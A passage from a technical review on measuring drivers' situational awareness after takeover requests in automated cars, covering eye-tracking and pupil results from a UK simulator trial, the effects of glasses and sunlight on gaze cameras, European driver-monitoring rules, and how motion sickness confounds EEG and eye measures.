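|---|---|---|
| Road | 21.6 | 23.8 |
| Speedometer | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Non-driving task | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Car's message display | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Right-hand mirror | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Rear-view mirror | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Elsewhere | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The two simulators gave very similar results, which is some evidence that looking times are repeatable, at least as group averages. The researchers conclude that drivers neglected their mirrors and so may not have regained the wider awareness they needed. They suggest that the car should give the reason for a takeover request, since drivers glanced at the message display even though it only told them to take control.

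It is less certain whether drivers missed anything. None of the other vehicles overtook or changed lanes, and drivers only had to change speed in the left-hand lane. The mirrors showed little that drivers needed to know, except perhaps whether someone was close behind before they braked. The same 0.3 seconds would be much more worrying in the German roadworks example, where a fast car is approaching in the next lane.

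Averages also don't show how looking time was distributed among drivers. If a typical mirror glance lasts 0.6 seconds, an average of 0.3 seconds could mean that half the drivers checked the mirror once. Only five of the 87 participants never looked at a mirror in any of their drives. The totals also don't show when drivers looked, and a mirror check before taking control is more useful than one 25 seconds afterwards. The researchers recommend measuring the time to the first mirror fixation in future work.

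The eye-tracking glasses may also have missed some mirror glances. The times in the table add up to about 25 seconds at Loughborough and 27 at UCL, but the period from the request to the end of the drive averaged about 34 seconds. The missing time presumably includes saccades, blinks and moments when the glasses lost track of the eyes, which tends to happen when the eyes turn far to one side, as they do to look at a side mirror. If drivers spent a tenth of the missing time looking at mirrors, the true mirror time would be at least double the recorded time.

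Looking at the road for a long time doesn't prove that a driver understood the traffic, and drivers can know what a sign says without looking at it. Each participant drove through the roadworks scenario about four times with the same speed limit, so by the last drive they could slow down correctly without reading the sign. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest changing the limit between drives.

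The results also show that a gaze threshold can transfer poorly from one experiment to another. Gaze entropy calculated from the average times is 0.92 at Loughborough and 0.87 at UCL. Ding and colleagues' published regression line would convert these values to SAGAT scores of about −1 and −2, on a scale that starts at 0. The two experiments divided the view into different areas, which alone may make the line useless here.

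### What makes a pupil change size

The eye-tracking glasses also recorded pupil diameter, which the researchers treated as a sign of mental effort and situational awareness. Light, arousal and viewing distance also change pupil diameter, and light has by far the largest effect. A young adult's pupil is about 2 millimetres wide in bright sunlight and up to 8 in darkness, while mental effort usually widens it by less than 0.5 millimetres. Arousal, such as the response to a sudden noise or an upsetting picture, typically adds a few tenths of a millimetre. Pupils also narrow when the eyes focus on something close, so looking up from a phone to a distant road tends to widen them.

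A formula from the 1940s gives a rough idea of the effect of light:

D = 4.9 − 3 tanh(0.4 log₁₀ L)

D is the pupil's diameter in millimetres, and L is the brightness of the view in candelas per square metre. The pupil is 3.20 millimetres wide at 40 candelas per square metre and 3.47 millimetres wide at 20. This halving of brightness widens the pupil by 0.27 millimetres, about as much as a fairly demanding mental task does. One simulated road can easily be twice as bright as another.

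Effort and arousal are also difficult to separate, because a takeover request is a sudden sound that gives the driver a difficult task. The pupil would widen both in a driver who had quickly understood the traffic and in one who was alarmed and had no idea what was happening.

### What the pupils did

The researchers divided the change in pupil diameter by the time from the takeover request until the driver reached a target speed, to get a rate in millimetres per second. They report that this rate was lower after the Tetris, puzzle and popcorn tasks and, to a lesser extent, the water task, but higher when drivers in the congestion scenario had had no task. They took a lower rate as a possible sign of reduced readiness to drive, and the higher rate as a sign of alertness or stress.

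These results come from two statistical models, one for both sites together and one that lets the effect of each task differ between sites. In both models, the comparison is with drivers who had been watching the film, not with drivers who had had no task. The second model gives these differences from the film condition:

| Condition | Loughborough (mm/s) | UCL (mm/s) | UCL minus Loughborough |
|---|---|---|---|
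| Tetris | −0.026 | −0.038 | −0.012 |
| Magazine | +0.010 | −0.014 | −0.024 |
| Puzzle | −0.036 | −0.050 | −0.014 |
| Water | −0.019 | +0.014 | +0.033 |
| Popcorn | −0.034 | +0.003 | +0.037 |
| No task, congestion | −0.008 | +0.065 | +0.073 |
| No task, roadworks | +0.009 | +0.009 | 0.000 |

The rate was lower after popcorn and water only at Loughborough, and higher with no task in congestion only at UCL. Across all eight conditions, including the film, the two sites' results correlate at just 0.37.

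The rate was low after Tetris and the puzzle at all the sites, but those drivers were not necessarily less ready. Solving a puzzle takes effort, so their pupils may already have been wide when the request came, with less room to widen. The low rate would then be a result of that earlier effort and wouldn't measure their awareness after the request.

### Could the displays explain the disagreement?

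Suppose a magazine page has a brightness of 20 candelas per square metre at both sites, while the simulated road has a brightness of 10 at one site and 40 at the other. When the driver looks up from the page, the formula predicts that the pupil will widen by 0.29 millimetres at the first site and narrow by 0.27 at the second. Averaged over ten seconds, the rates of change in pupil size would differ by about 0.056 millimetres per second, even if both drivers understood the traffic equally well. This is larger than all but one of the differences in the last column of the table.

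The pattern of the disagreement fits this explanation quite well. Drivers had to look away from the road for the film, Tetris, the magazine and the puzzle, so the light reaching their eyes changed when they looked up. With water, popcorn or either of the two no-task conditions, they could already be watching the road. UCL's rates minus Loughborough's were on average 0.048 millimetres per second lower in the first four conditions than in the other four. A brighter road display at UCL would have this effect. But this grouping is based on the results, and the researchers give no brightness figures that could confirm the explanation. Brightness also doesn't easily explain why the two no-task conditions differed so much at UCL.

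Dividing the change in pupil size by time causes a separate problem, because drivers who reach the target speed sooner get a higher rate from the same change. In the congestion scenario at Loughborough, drivers reached the target speed about 8.3 seconds after the request if they had been reading the magazine and 10.6 seconds after it if they had been watching the film. At UCL, the times were 11.2 and 11.3 seconds. If every driver's pupils widened by 0.5 millimetres, the magazine would appear to raise the rate by 0.013 millimetres per second compared with the film at Loughborough, and to have almost no effect at UCL. That would account for about half of the disagreement over the magazine.

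The rate also can't be calculated when the driver never reached the target speed, which happened in 17 per cent of drives at UCL and 10 per cent at Loughborough. Some of these drivers had probably failed to understand what the situation required, so the pupil analysis leaves out some of the people most relevant to a study of situational awareness.

### Seven rows for every drive

The pupil results are also less certain than they appear. The researchers publish two standard measures of how well each model fits, AIC and BIC. For a model that estimates k quantities from n rows of data,

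BIC − AIC = k(ln n − 2)

The first pupil model estimates 12 quantities, and its two measures differ by 75.371, so it must have used about 3,948 rows of data. But 87 people making eight drives each would produce at most 696 drives. The researchers measured gaze in seven areas, and 3,948 is exactly 7 × 564. The data probably had one row per area for each of 564 drives, with the same pupil result copied into all seven rows. The analysis of whether drivers had put their task away also appears to use seven rows per drive (3,472, or 7 × 496), although each drive has only one yes-or-no answer.

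Copying rows doesn't change the size of an effect, but it makes the estimate look more precise than it is. If the rows were copied, every t statistic in the pupil models is too large by a factor of √7, or about 2.6. A result is significant if its t is above about 2.

| Result | Published t | Corrected t |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris, both sites | −7.6 | −2.9 |
| Puzzle, both sites | −9.7 | −3.7 |
| No task in congestion, both sites | 9.9 | 3.7 |
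| Popcorn, Loughborough | −3.7 | −1.4 |
| Water, Loughborough | −2.1 | −0.8 |
| Difference between sites: popcorn | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Difference between sites: no task in congestion | 7.2 | 2.7 |

After the correction, there is no good evidence that popcorn or water affected the pupils. The low rates after Tetris and the puzzle remain significant, as does the disagreement over drivers with no task in congestion. Some tasks therefore probably affected the pupils, but the cause of this effect is unclear.

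### No direct test of awareness

The main limitation of the trial is that the researchers did not use SAGAT. They mention criticisms that it misses moment-to-moment changes in drivers' perceptions and focuses on narrow aspects of awareness. Instead they combined gaze, pupil size, driving behaviour and questionnaires. Without a direct test of awareness, nobody can tell whether the drivers who looked at the mirrors, or whose pupils widened most, knew more about the traffic.

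The questionnaires could not fill this gap. Average SART scores ranged only from 34 to 38 per cent, with no significant differences between tasks, and the lowest average came from the roadworks drives with no task. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between tasks either, even though participants found some tasks more absorbing. On a five-point immersion scale, the phone tasks, magazine and puzzle averaged between 3.1 and 3.9, and eating and drinking between 1.7 and 2.6. Participants gave the SART and workload ratings after half a minute of manual driving, so the effects of the task may have worn off.

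The SART scores may also be flawed. The researchers say they summed the answers, whereas the standard formula, U − (D − S), subtracts the demands of the situation. Suppose a harder scene raises a driver's demand rating from 6 to 12 and lowers their understanding from 8 to 5, while their supply of attention stays the same. The standard score falls by 9, but a simple sum rises by 3. If the researchers did add up all the answers, a confusing situation could produce a higher awareness score.

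Driving behaviour was not a good substitute for SAGAT either. The researchers reasoned that a driver who slowed down for the roadworks must have understood the signs, so they measured the time to reach a target speed. In the roadworks scenario, average times ranged from 2.6 to 4.7 seconds across conditions at Loughborough and from 14.4 to 19.0 seconds at UCL. UCL's drivers are unlikely to have been so much less aware. Some of them said the steering felt too light or too stiff, and between 37 and 64 per cent strayed from their lane in each condition, compared with 0 to 31 per cent at Loughborough. These measures seem to depend more on the simulator than on the driver's awareness.

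The tasks also had an odd effect on how soon drivers slowed down. At UCL's roadworks, drivers with no task took 18.9 seconds to reach the target speed, while those who had been "eating popcorn" took 14.4 seconds. In the statistical model for both sites, drivers also slowed down sooner after popcorn, the film or the puzzle than after no task. However, the researchers' summary lists these three tasks as delaying drivers at the roadworks.

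SAGAT would have been easy to add, because the simulation already paused after every drive. Asking a few questions about the surrounding traffic at that point would have produced almost 700 sets of answers to compare with the eye-tracking data. But a pause 30 seconds after the takeover would have been rather late, since drivers would already have had plenty of time to look around. The researchers could instead have frozen half of the drives at the moment of takeover and let the other half continue, to measure both awareness and driving.

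### The missing EEG results

The Department for Transport left the EEG results for a separate report, which had apparently not come out by December 2026. The recordings could be valuable. If all 59 people who could wear the cap completed their eight drives, UCL has EEG from 472 takeovers, about five times as many as in the thirty-driver experiment at Purdue and Ford.

The 472 takeover requests are enough to study the brain's average response to a request. Averaging over all of them would reduce background activity of 20 microvolts to about 0.9, so a response of 5 microvolts would stand out clearly. Averaging over one person's eight requests would leave a background of about 7 microvolts, which is larger than the response itself. UCL's equipment also removed slow drifts by filtering out activity below 2 hertz, which would weaken or distort the slower parts of the response.

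Without SAGAT scores, though, researchers could not validate even a very clear EEG response as a sign of awareness.

### EEG in a self-driving shuttle

The government had already recorded EEG in real self-driving vehicles. *The Great Self-Driving Exploration* (2023), a Department for Transport study, covers 94 recordings from 82 members of the public. Most came from passengers on a shuttle that drove for about 15 minutes on public roads. The rest came from people who rode in a small pod in a pedestrian area or walked around the same area.

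Participants wore a light headset with five electrodes moistened with salt water. The manufacturer's software converted band power into scores for six states: engagement, excitement, focus, interest, stress and relaxation. Excitement was higher during the ride than in a short recording beforehand, and highest in the first five minutes. Stress was generally low. The researchers conclude that people responded positively to the ride, which agrees with the participants' questionnaire answers.

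None of the six scores measures situational awareness. A passenger could be excited, interested and free of stress without having noticed a cyclist in front of the shuttle. Passengers also had less reason to follow the traffic than a driver in conditional automation, because nobody would ask them to take over.

The scores may not have measured emotions very well either. Four of the five electrodes were on the forehead and at the sides of the head, where signals from the eyes and jaw muscles are strong. Participants also closed their eyes for part of the initial recording, which normally raises alpha power, so some of the difference between that recording and the ride could come from opening their eyes and looking around.

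The excitement scores may also partly reflect movement, because they rose when the shuttle accelerated or turned, which would have moved passengers' heads and bodies. However, the scores fell when it slowed down, which also moves the head, so movement alone doesn't easily explain the pattern. The Department for Transport acknowledges that recording outside a laboratory made the signals harder to process and that the researchers had to discard some of the data. The study shows that researchers can record EEG in a moving vehicle on public roads, at least with passengers who sit still and have nothing to do.

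## Glasses, sunglasses and sunlight

The British trial excluded people who needed glasses to drive, but other experiments have included them. *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults' Autonomic Arousal*, a study of automated driving, replaced participants' spectacles with prescription lenses attached to the eye-tracking glasses. A car maker can't exclude drivers who need glasses or fit prescription lenses to an eye tracker for them, and has to monitor drivers in whatever they are wearing and in any light.

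### What a lens does to the camera's view

When the driver wears glasses, the eye tracker's infrared light reflects off the front and back of each lens as well as off the cornea. An uncoated lens surface reflects only about 4 per cent of the light, but it is much flatter than the cornea, so its reflection spreads out less. At some head angles, the camera can receive more than a hundred times as much light from the lens as from the cornea.

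A bright reflection on glasses may cover the pupil or the corneal reflection, and the tracker then records nothing. The tracker may also mistake a smaller reflection for the corneal reflection. *The Effect of Real-time Headbox Adjustments on Data Quality* describes both problems for glasses and contact lenses. The second problem is worse because software can flag missing data but can't easily recognise a wrong gaze direction.

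Anti-reflective coatings don't necessarily help. Manufacturers design them mainly for visible light, and some reflect more near-infrared light than a bare lens does.

Lenses also bend light. Someone who looks through a point away from the centre of a lens sees objects shifted by roughly

shift in degrees = 0.57 × lens strength in dioptres × distance from the centre in centimetres

When a moderately short-sighted driver looks through a −4 dioptre lens one centimetre from its centre, the lens shifts the line of sight by about two degrees. The eye turns that much less than it would without glasses, so a tracker that ignores the lens places the gaze too close to straight ahead. Lenses for long-sighted people have the opposite effect. Calibrating the tracker while the driver wears the glasses removes much of this error, but it can return when the glasses slide down the nose.

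A thick glasses frame can hide part of the pupil when the driver lowers or turns their head, and software may misidentify the frame as an eyelid.

Many sunglasses that look dark to a person let most near-infrared light through, so the eye-tracking camera records the pupils clearly. Others block it, and the camera records two dark patches instead.

### What direct sunlight does

Sunlight contains a lot of near-infrared light, which can mask the light from the eye tracker's lamp. If the sun shines from one side, half of the face may be too bright for the camera and the other half too dark. Drivers also squint, which hides part of the pupil, and their pupils shrink. Glasses add reflections of the sky and the side windows, and these reflections move as the car turns.

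Engineers can reduce interference from sunlight by fitting the camera with a filter that passes only the wavelength of the eye tracker's lamp, and by flashing the lamp during very short exposures. This works less well when the light changes quickly. On a road lined with trees ten metres apart, a car travelling at 110 km/h passes about three trees a second, so the camera may still be adjusting to one shadow when the next arrives.

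### From the mirror to the road

Suppose a driver looks at the middle of a rear-view mirror that is 6 centimetres high and 60 centimetres from the eyes. The mirror's lower edge is 3 centimetres below the point the driver is looking at. A downward error of three degrees moves the estimated gaze by

60 × tan 3° ≈ 3.1 centimetres

The tracker therefore records the driver's glance at the mirror as a look through the windscreen at the road. At the roadworks, the system might warn a driver who had just seen the fast car in that mirror.

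An error that varies from one look to the next misplaces only some looks. If vertical errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one degree, the tracker records fewer than one in 200 of these mirror looks as outside the mirror. With a standard deviation of three degrees, it records about a third of them as outside.

### How much accuracy glasses cost

Rangesh, Zhang and Trivedi (2020), in *Gaze Preserving CycleGANs for Eyeglass Removal & Persistent Gaze Estimation*, measured how glasses affect gaze estimation in a car. They mounted an infrared camera beside the rear-view mirror and recorded 13 people by day and night. Participants looked at one of six places, such as the road, a mirror or the radio, while moving their heads. The researchers trained neural networks to sort images of the eye region into seven categories, one for each place and one for closed eyes and looks at the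 lap.

| Images used for training | Accuracy without glasses | Accuracy with glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Without glasses | 87.0% | 33.3% |
| With glasses | 76.3% | 73.3% |
| Both | 82.4% | 61.2% |

A network trained only on drivers without glasses was nearly useless for drivers who wore them. At night, its accuracy for drivers with glasses was 21 per cent, compared with about 14 per cent for guessing among seven equally common categories. Adding drivers with glasses to the training data helped a great deal, but accuracy was still lower for them than for drivers without glasses.

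Part of the remaining gap may come from the training data, which included nine people without glasses but only five with them. This can't be the whole explanation, because even the network trained only on images with glasses did slightly better when the driver took them off. Daylight also reduced accuracy more when the driver wore glasses. For networks trained and tested on the same eyewear condition, accuracy was eight percentage points lower by day than at night with glasses, and three points lower without them.

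All of these accuracies come from one driver, recorded with and without glasses. Differences between people therefore can't explain the losses, but another driver's glasses could cause much larger or smaller ones.

*Eye Tracking in Virtual Reality* reports a median error of 0.86 degrees for a tracker built into a headset, across 13,320 trials with 18 people. The error was five degrees or more in only 237 trials, but 205 of those came from people who wore glasses. A tracker with a low median error can therefore still make occasional errors large enough to record a glance at a mirror as a glance at the road. A dashboard camera would probably make large errors more often than a headset, because it is farther from the eyes and exposed to sunlight.

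Glasses can also cause problems for eye trackers that don't use the corneal reflection. *I2DNet* tested three systems that estimate gaze from the appearance of the face and eyes on seven people with glasses and nine without. The people with glasses missed more on-screen targets with all three systems, although the difference was not statistically significant for one of them.

### What European rules require a camera to detect

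The EU now requires new cars to have a distraction warning. According to Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU law, the requirement has applied to all new vehicles in the relevant categories since 7 July 2026. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require the system to warn a driver who looks down into the cabin for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or above, or for more than 6 seconds at 20 km/h or above. "Down" means more than 30 degrees below eye level, with exceptions around the windows and far to the sides.

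An advanced driver distraction warning (ADDW) system will warn a driver who reads a phone in their lap, but not one who stares at the lorry in front and never checks a mirror. In March 2026, UN member countries voted 35 to none to adopt a regulation based on the EU's, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

The EU allows car makers to turn off the distraction warning while another system does all the driving, provided that system has suitable driver monitoring. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is therefore more relevant to conditional automation. It requires the car to treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as a blink and a deliberate head movement, have shown in the past 30 seconds that the driver is available. A driver absorbed in a game of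 Tetris can still count as available because they continue to blink and move.

Regulation 157 also defines an attentive driver, which matters when the driver takes hold of the wheel after a takeover request. Drivers count as attentive if they do any one of three things: look mainly at the road ahead, look at the mirrors, or move their head mainly towards the driving task. The simulator drivers who looked at a motorcycle and then pulled out in front of it would have counted as attentive. A 2025 supplement listed by GlobalAutoRegs changes terminology and the conditions for lane changes, but not these definitions.

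Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, sets more detailed requirements, but they are voluntary. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) awards up to 25 points for driver monitoring. To earn all 25, a system has to detect long looks away from the road, repeated short ones, phone use, drowsiness, other impairment such as drunkenness, closed eyes and an unresponsive driver.

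Even a look at a mirror counts as a distraction if it lasts three to four seconds. The car doesn't have to sound a warning, but it can earn points by making its emergency braking or lane-keeping support more sensitive. That may be sensible, since the driver isn't watching the road ahead, but the driver may be judging whether a fast car will leave room to merge.

The three sets of requirements use gaze direction, eye closure, head movement and other signs of the driver's state. None includes a check of what the driver has understood about the traffic. A separate EU rule on drowsiness doesn't depend on a view of the eyes, because systems can assess alertness from steering patterns, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

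### Which glasses and which light?

The requirements differ more in the conditions a camera has to handle.

| | EU distraction warning | UN Regulation 157, driver monitoring | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear glasses | Test driver wears none unless the car maker allows them | No specific requirement | Must work, even with thick rims |
| Dark sunglasses | Same as for clear glasses | No specific requirement | Must work or tell the driver that it doesn't |
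| Light | Must work by day and night | No specific requirement | Must work from 1 to 100,000 lux |

The EU requires evidence that the system works for a representative part of the driving population, but only within limits that the manufacturer declares. These limits can cover the driver's characteristics and the environment. The official test also minimises the effect of sunlight. A car could therefore pass that test even if none of the test drivers wore glasses.

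The test also allows for occasional misses, since the system fails only if it misses the same gaze target three times in a row. A camera that missed one look in ten at random would have a one in 1,000 chance of failing at each target, or about a 3 per cent chance over 14 targets tested at two speeds. Glasses would be more likely than random misses to cause a failure, because the same reflection may hide the same pupil every time. Including a few test drivers with different glasses would make the test much more informative.

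Euro NCAP defines clear eyewear as letting through more than 70 per cent of light and dark sunglasses as letting through less than 15 per cent, both at the camera's own wavelength. Some sunglasses that look black to a passenger could therefore count as clear. The lamp's light passes through the lens twice, on its way to the eye and back, so these limits correspond to

0.70² = 49 per cent and 0.15² ≈ 2 per cent

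of the light that would reach the camera without glasses. The protocol lists no requirement for lenses between the two limits, where the returning light varies more than twentyfold.

A system that doesn't work with dark sunglasses has to notify the driver within ten seconds. The notification is useful to the driver, but the car still has no gaze data for the rest of a sunny journey.

Euro NCAP's checks are narrower than its requirements. The *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) has the test driver wear one randomly chosen accessory, which can be a cap, a brimless hat, dark sunglasses or a face mask, but not ordinary spectacles. The laboratory also avoids strong shadows and driving towards or away from direct sun. The evidence that a camera works with clear glasses and in bright sun therefore comes mainly from the manufacturer's documents. A separate drive on public roads may reveal some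 failures, since the test driver notes unnecessary warnings, but a driver who watches the road properly won't discover which distractions the camera misses.

### What each remedy loses

A second camera can film the eyes from an angle where the reflection doesn't cover the pupil. If each camera lost the eyes 20 per cent of the time and the losses were unrelated, both would lose them at once 4 per cent of the time. But dark lenses and strong sun affect both cameras together, so the gain is smaller. Rangesh and colleagues mention a system with two infrared cameras that performed well on drivers with and without glasses, but they argue that such systems tend to overfit their training data and do worse in new settings.

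Moving the lamp away from the camera is a cheaper way to reduce reflections from glasses. At a distance of 70 centimetres, moving it 20 centimetres sideways changes the angle of the light by about 16 degrees, so the lens has to turn by about 8 degrees to send the same reflection into the camera. This keeps the reflection off the pupil while the driver faces forwards, but the reflection may cover the pupil when the driver turns to a mirror. Two lamps that flash alternately work better, because the pupil may be clear in one lamp's image when a reflection covers it in the other's. However, the tracker then has fewer usable images per second, and alternating the lamps doesn't help with reflections of the sky.

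When the camera cannot see the eyes, software can fall back on head pose, the direction the head points. Glasses hide little of the head, but people often move their eyes without turning it. Euro NCAP calls these "lizard" movements, as opposed to "owl" movements, in which the head turns too. If a driver looks at a mirror 40 degrees to the left by turning the head 25 degrees and the eyes 15, head pose alone places the gaze 15 degrees short of the mirror. If the same driver glances down at a phone with the eyes only, head pose places the gaze on the road.

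Euro NCAP calls a system "degraded" when it has lost eye tracking and has only head pose left. Under Regulation 157, by contrast, head movement is sufficient evidence of attention. The European Commission also allows fallback measures, but the body that tests the car does not pass the list of them to the approval authority.

Rangesh and colleagues trained one neural network to redraw the eye region without glasses and another to put the glasses back. If the second network can restore the original image, the first has probably kept most of the original's information. But an ordinary network of this kind can still change where the eyes are pointing, so the researchers added a gaze classifier that penalised the network during training if the redrawn eyes appeared to look at a different part of the car.

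Gaze estimates reportedly improve with this method. However, the penalty covers only the seven broad gaze categories, so the redrawn pupil could shift the apparent gaze from the lorry to the lane beside it, since both are within the windscreen category. If a reflection covers the pupil completely, the network can only estimate the pupil's position from the eyelids and the rest of the image. The result may look like a clear eye, which makes such an estimate harder to detect than a gap in the data.

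### Measures that tolerate coarse gaze data

Some measures of situational awareness don't need precise gaze tracking. One is the time spent looking at the driving scene after a takeover request, which Liang and colleagues linked to SAGAT scores. A phone in the lap may be 40 degrees below the road, so a tracker with an error of five degrees will rarely confuse the two. A coarse tracker can also record how soon the driver looks up after the request. Head pose is enough to detect a look over the shoulder, but not to determine what the driver saw.

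Mirror checks are less robust, as the rear-view mirror example shows. This matters because fixations on that mirror were the most informative measure in Zhou and colleagues' video model. Glances at the side mirrors are easier to distinguish from glances at the road ahead, but a glance through the side window may still be mistaken for one at the mirror.

Gaze entropy is much more fragile. Take a driver who looks only at the road ahead, so the true entropy is 0. If the camera classifies 87 per cent of images correctly and spreads its errors evenly over the six other categories, the calculated entropy is

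H = −(0.87 log₂ 0.87 + 0.13 log₂ (0.13/6)) ≈ 0.89

At 73 per cent accuracy, roughly what Rangesh and colleagues found with glasses, the entropy is 1.54. Putting on glasses would raise it by 0.65 even if the driver's gaze never moved. In Ding and colleagues' regression, a change of 0.1 in entropy covered the whole range of SAGAT scores. The effect of glasses could be smaller, because real errors would cluster in neighbouring areas and averaging several images would remove some of them, but it would have to be much smaller for entropy to be useful.

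Measured fixation duration can be inaccurate even when the gaze direction is accurate. If a reflection hides the pupil for 100 milliseconds in the middle of a 600-millisecond fixation, the software may record two fixations of 250 milliseconds each. Pupil size is also unreliable, because a lens for short-sightedness makes the eye look smaller and a reflection can cover the pupil's edge.

Coarse gaze data are also unsuitable for most measures that require telling individual road users apart, because two cars 100 metres ahead in neighbouring lanes are only about two degrees apart. The loss of precision may matter less for predicting which relevant road users a driver will recognise, since precise gaze added little to that prediction in the Delft experiment. It matters more for fixation-related band power. If the tracker attributes a look at the fast car to the lorry, the analyst will pair the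 EEG from that look with the driver's answer to the wrong SAGAT question.

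## Motion sickness

A driver who reads while the car drives itself may become carsick. Sickness can alter EEG and eye signals without changing what the driver knows about the traffic, which makes those signals less specific to situational awareness. But sickness may also keep a driver from noticing the traffic, and a signal that responds to it would then partly reflect a real loss of awareness.

### Why reading makes passengers ill

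The balance organs in the inner ear detect when a car turns, brakes or sways. Someone reading looks at a page that moves with the car, so their eyes detect almost no movement. According to a leading theory, this conflict between the senses causes motion sickness. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, explains in *Joint research on motion sickness essential for autonomous vehicle acceptance* (2024) that drivers feel much less discomfort because they can anticipate their own steering and braking. They lose this advantage in conditional automation, and if they look down at a phone, they can't see bends coming either.

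Slow swaying is especially unpleasant. At about 0.2 hertz, or one swing every five seconds, the inner ear does not reliably distinguish sideways movement from tilt.

In a simulator with a fixed seat, the conflict is reversed because the eyes see motion but the inner ear detects none. A driver who reads there may feel better than one who watches the road, since the page and the seat are both still. In a real car, the reader is more likely to feel ill. Sickness could therefore bias a comparison between reading and doing nothing one way in a simulator and the other way in a real car.

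*Sick of being driven?* (Metzulat, Metz and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,999 people in Germany, Poland, Sweden and Spain. Thirty per cent had been carsick at least once as adults. In this group, 48 per cent of those who rated reading said it made them sick often or always, and 45 per cent said the same of using a smartphone. About a third usually had symptoms within five minutes. Motorways caused less sickness than bends, so carsickness may be uncommon in cars that drive themselves only on motorways.

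### EEG in sick passengers

In *Spatial and temporal EEG dynamics of motion sickness* (Chen, Duann and colleagues, 2010), 24 people aged 21 to 24 rode in a model car on a moving platform, surrounded by a projected tunnel. They rode as passengers for 10 minutes on a straight road, 40 on a winding one and 15 on another straight one. They used a joystick to report their sickness continuously, from 0 to 5. Four never felt sick and one became too sick to include, which left 19.

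The movement itself affected the EEG. When the winding road began, alpha power fell over the parietal and motor areas. As people became sicker, alpha and theta power rose. Theta power over the back of the head more than tripled, rising by more than 5 decibels. Parietal beta power fell by 2 decibels, or 37 per cent.

Alpha power had a correlation of up to 0.5 with the sickness ratings. That figure is probably somewhat inflated, because Chen and colleagues selected the five groups of EEG components that correlated best with the ratings. In one of these groups, alpha power seemed to rise about a minute before the ratings did, and they suggest using it to predict sickness. But they had smoothed the ratings over 100 seconds. If each smoothed value was the average of the previous 100 seconds, the smoothing alone delayed the ratings by about 50 seconds.

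*Changes in Electroencephalography Activity of Sensory Areas Linked to Car Sickness* (Henry, Bougard and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in a real car. Nine people who were highly prone to motion sickness sat beside a professional driver who wove between pylons at 35 km/h for about 20 minutes. They wore 14 dry electrodes and rated their sickness from 0 to 4 after each run. The ratings peaked at an average of 1.6 after about 12 minutes. The table compares band power at that peak with the baseline.

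| Area | Theta | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Parietal | +20% | +32% |
| Back of the head | +15% | +17% |

Alpha and theta power both returned to baseline once the car had parked. But parietal theta power had already risen by 14 per cent in the first two runs, when people had few symptoms, so much of the theta increase may come from the unfamiliar movement. Drowsiness, which is a symptom of motion sickness, could explain some of the alpha increase. Alpha and theta power also rose over the hour in Scanlon and colleagues' monotonous simulated drives.

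The findings for beta power are less consistent. In Henry and colleagues' experiment, beta power didn't change significantly between the stages of the ride. *A Wearable Brain–Computer Interface for Mitigating Car Sickness via Attention Shifting* reports that, on real car rides, beta's share of EEG power over the forehead fell as sickness rose. The correlations were between −0.21 and −0.26, so sickness accounted for at most 7 per cent of the variance in that share.

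Sickness caused by moving images alone may affect the EEG differently. Henry and colleagues cite studies of this kind in which alpha and theta power fell, but *Mismatch of Visual-Vestibular Information in Virtual Reality* reports that theta and lower alpha power rose in people who sat still while the virtual scene moved. A correction for sickness developed in a fixed simulator could therefore increase the error in a real car.

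### Sick but aware, or well but unaware

These changes overlap with EEG signals that researchers have linked to awareness. Wang, He and colleagues found lower parietal alpha power in drivers who rated their situational awareness higher. A system based on that result could class a carsick driver as unaware even if they had seen the cones, the lorry and the fast car.

The engagement index, β / (α + θ), would make the same mistake. In the earlier example, a driver with beta, alpha and theta power of 6, 8 and 4 had an index of 0.5. If alpha rises by 32 per cent and theta by 20 per cent, as in the real car, and beta stays the same, the index becomes

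6 / (8 × 1.32 + 4 × 1.20) ≈ 0.39

The driver appears less engaged, although nothing in this calculation depends on what they know about the traffic.

Conversely, a driver who is still reading email could appear more attentive because the car has just entered a series of bends. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, alpha power fell when the road began to wind, before the passengers became very sick.

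### Pupils and gaze

Motion sickness could also confound eye tracking. *Non-Contact Measurement of Motion Sickness Using Pupillary Rhythms from an Infrared Camera* reports that pupils were larger and varied more in size when people had motion sickness. The researchers interpret this as a sign of high cognitive load, as others do with wide pupils in drivers. In pupil data, a sick driver with nothing to do could therefore look like a healthy one who is working hard, just as task load can look like a change in awareness.

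Fixations are harder to interpret. In *Could sound be used as a strategy for reducing symptoms*, people heard one of two kinds of background sound during exposure to a stimulus that causes motion sickness. Fixations became more numerous and longer over time with one sound but not with the other. But how sick people felt did not differ significantly between the sounds, so the difference in fixations may reflect something other than sickness, or may be due to chance.

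*Slide to Report* (2026) describes eye measures for tracking sickness in virtual reality, including gaze dispersion, pupil diameter, and the number and length of fixations. Other researchers have used all of these to estimate situational awareness. *How Early Can You Tell?* (2026) notes that eye movements also indicate attention, workload and fatigue. A model trained to detect any one of these states could therefore respond to the others.

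Sickness could also narrow a driver's gaze. In Metzulat and colleagues' survey, 21 per cent said they would avoid actions such as turning their head or looking down at the speedometer if they drove while carsick. Many people also look at the horizon to feel better, and a driver who does this after a takeover request will have lower gaze entropy. As with mental tasks, the lower entropy could mean that the driver has missed the fast car, or only that they checked the mirror earlier.

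### Does sickness make takeovers worse?

When Metzulat and colleagues asked all their respondents to imagine having symptoms of motion sickness, 36 per cent said they would not feel fit to drive, 25 per cent said they would, and the rest didn't know.

The best evidence comes from two experiments summarised in *How carsickness affects cognitive and driving performance* (2025). In the first, 67 people did four kinds of task before and after a ride that made them carsick. Afterwards they reacted more slowly and had worse hand-eye coordination, and they tended to do worse at rotating shapes in their minds. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sickness, because a long ride can also make people tired.

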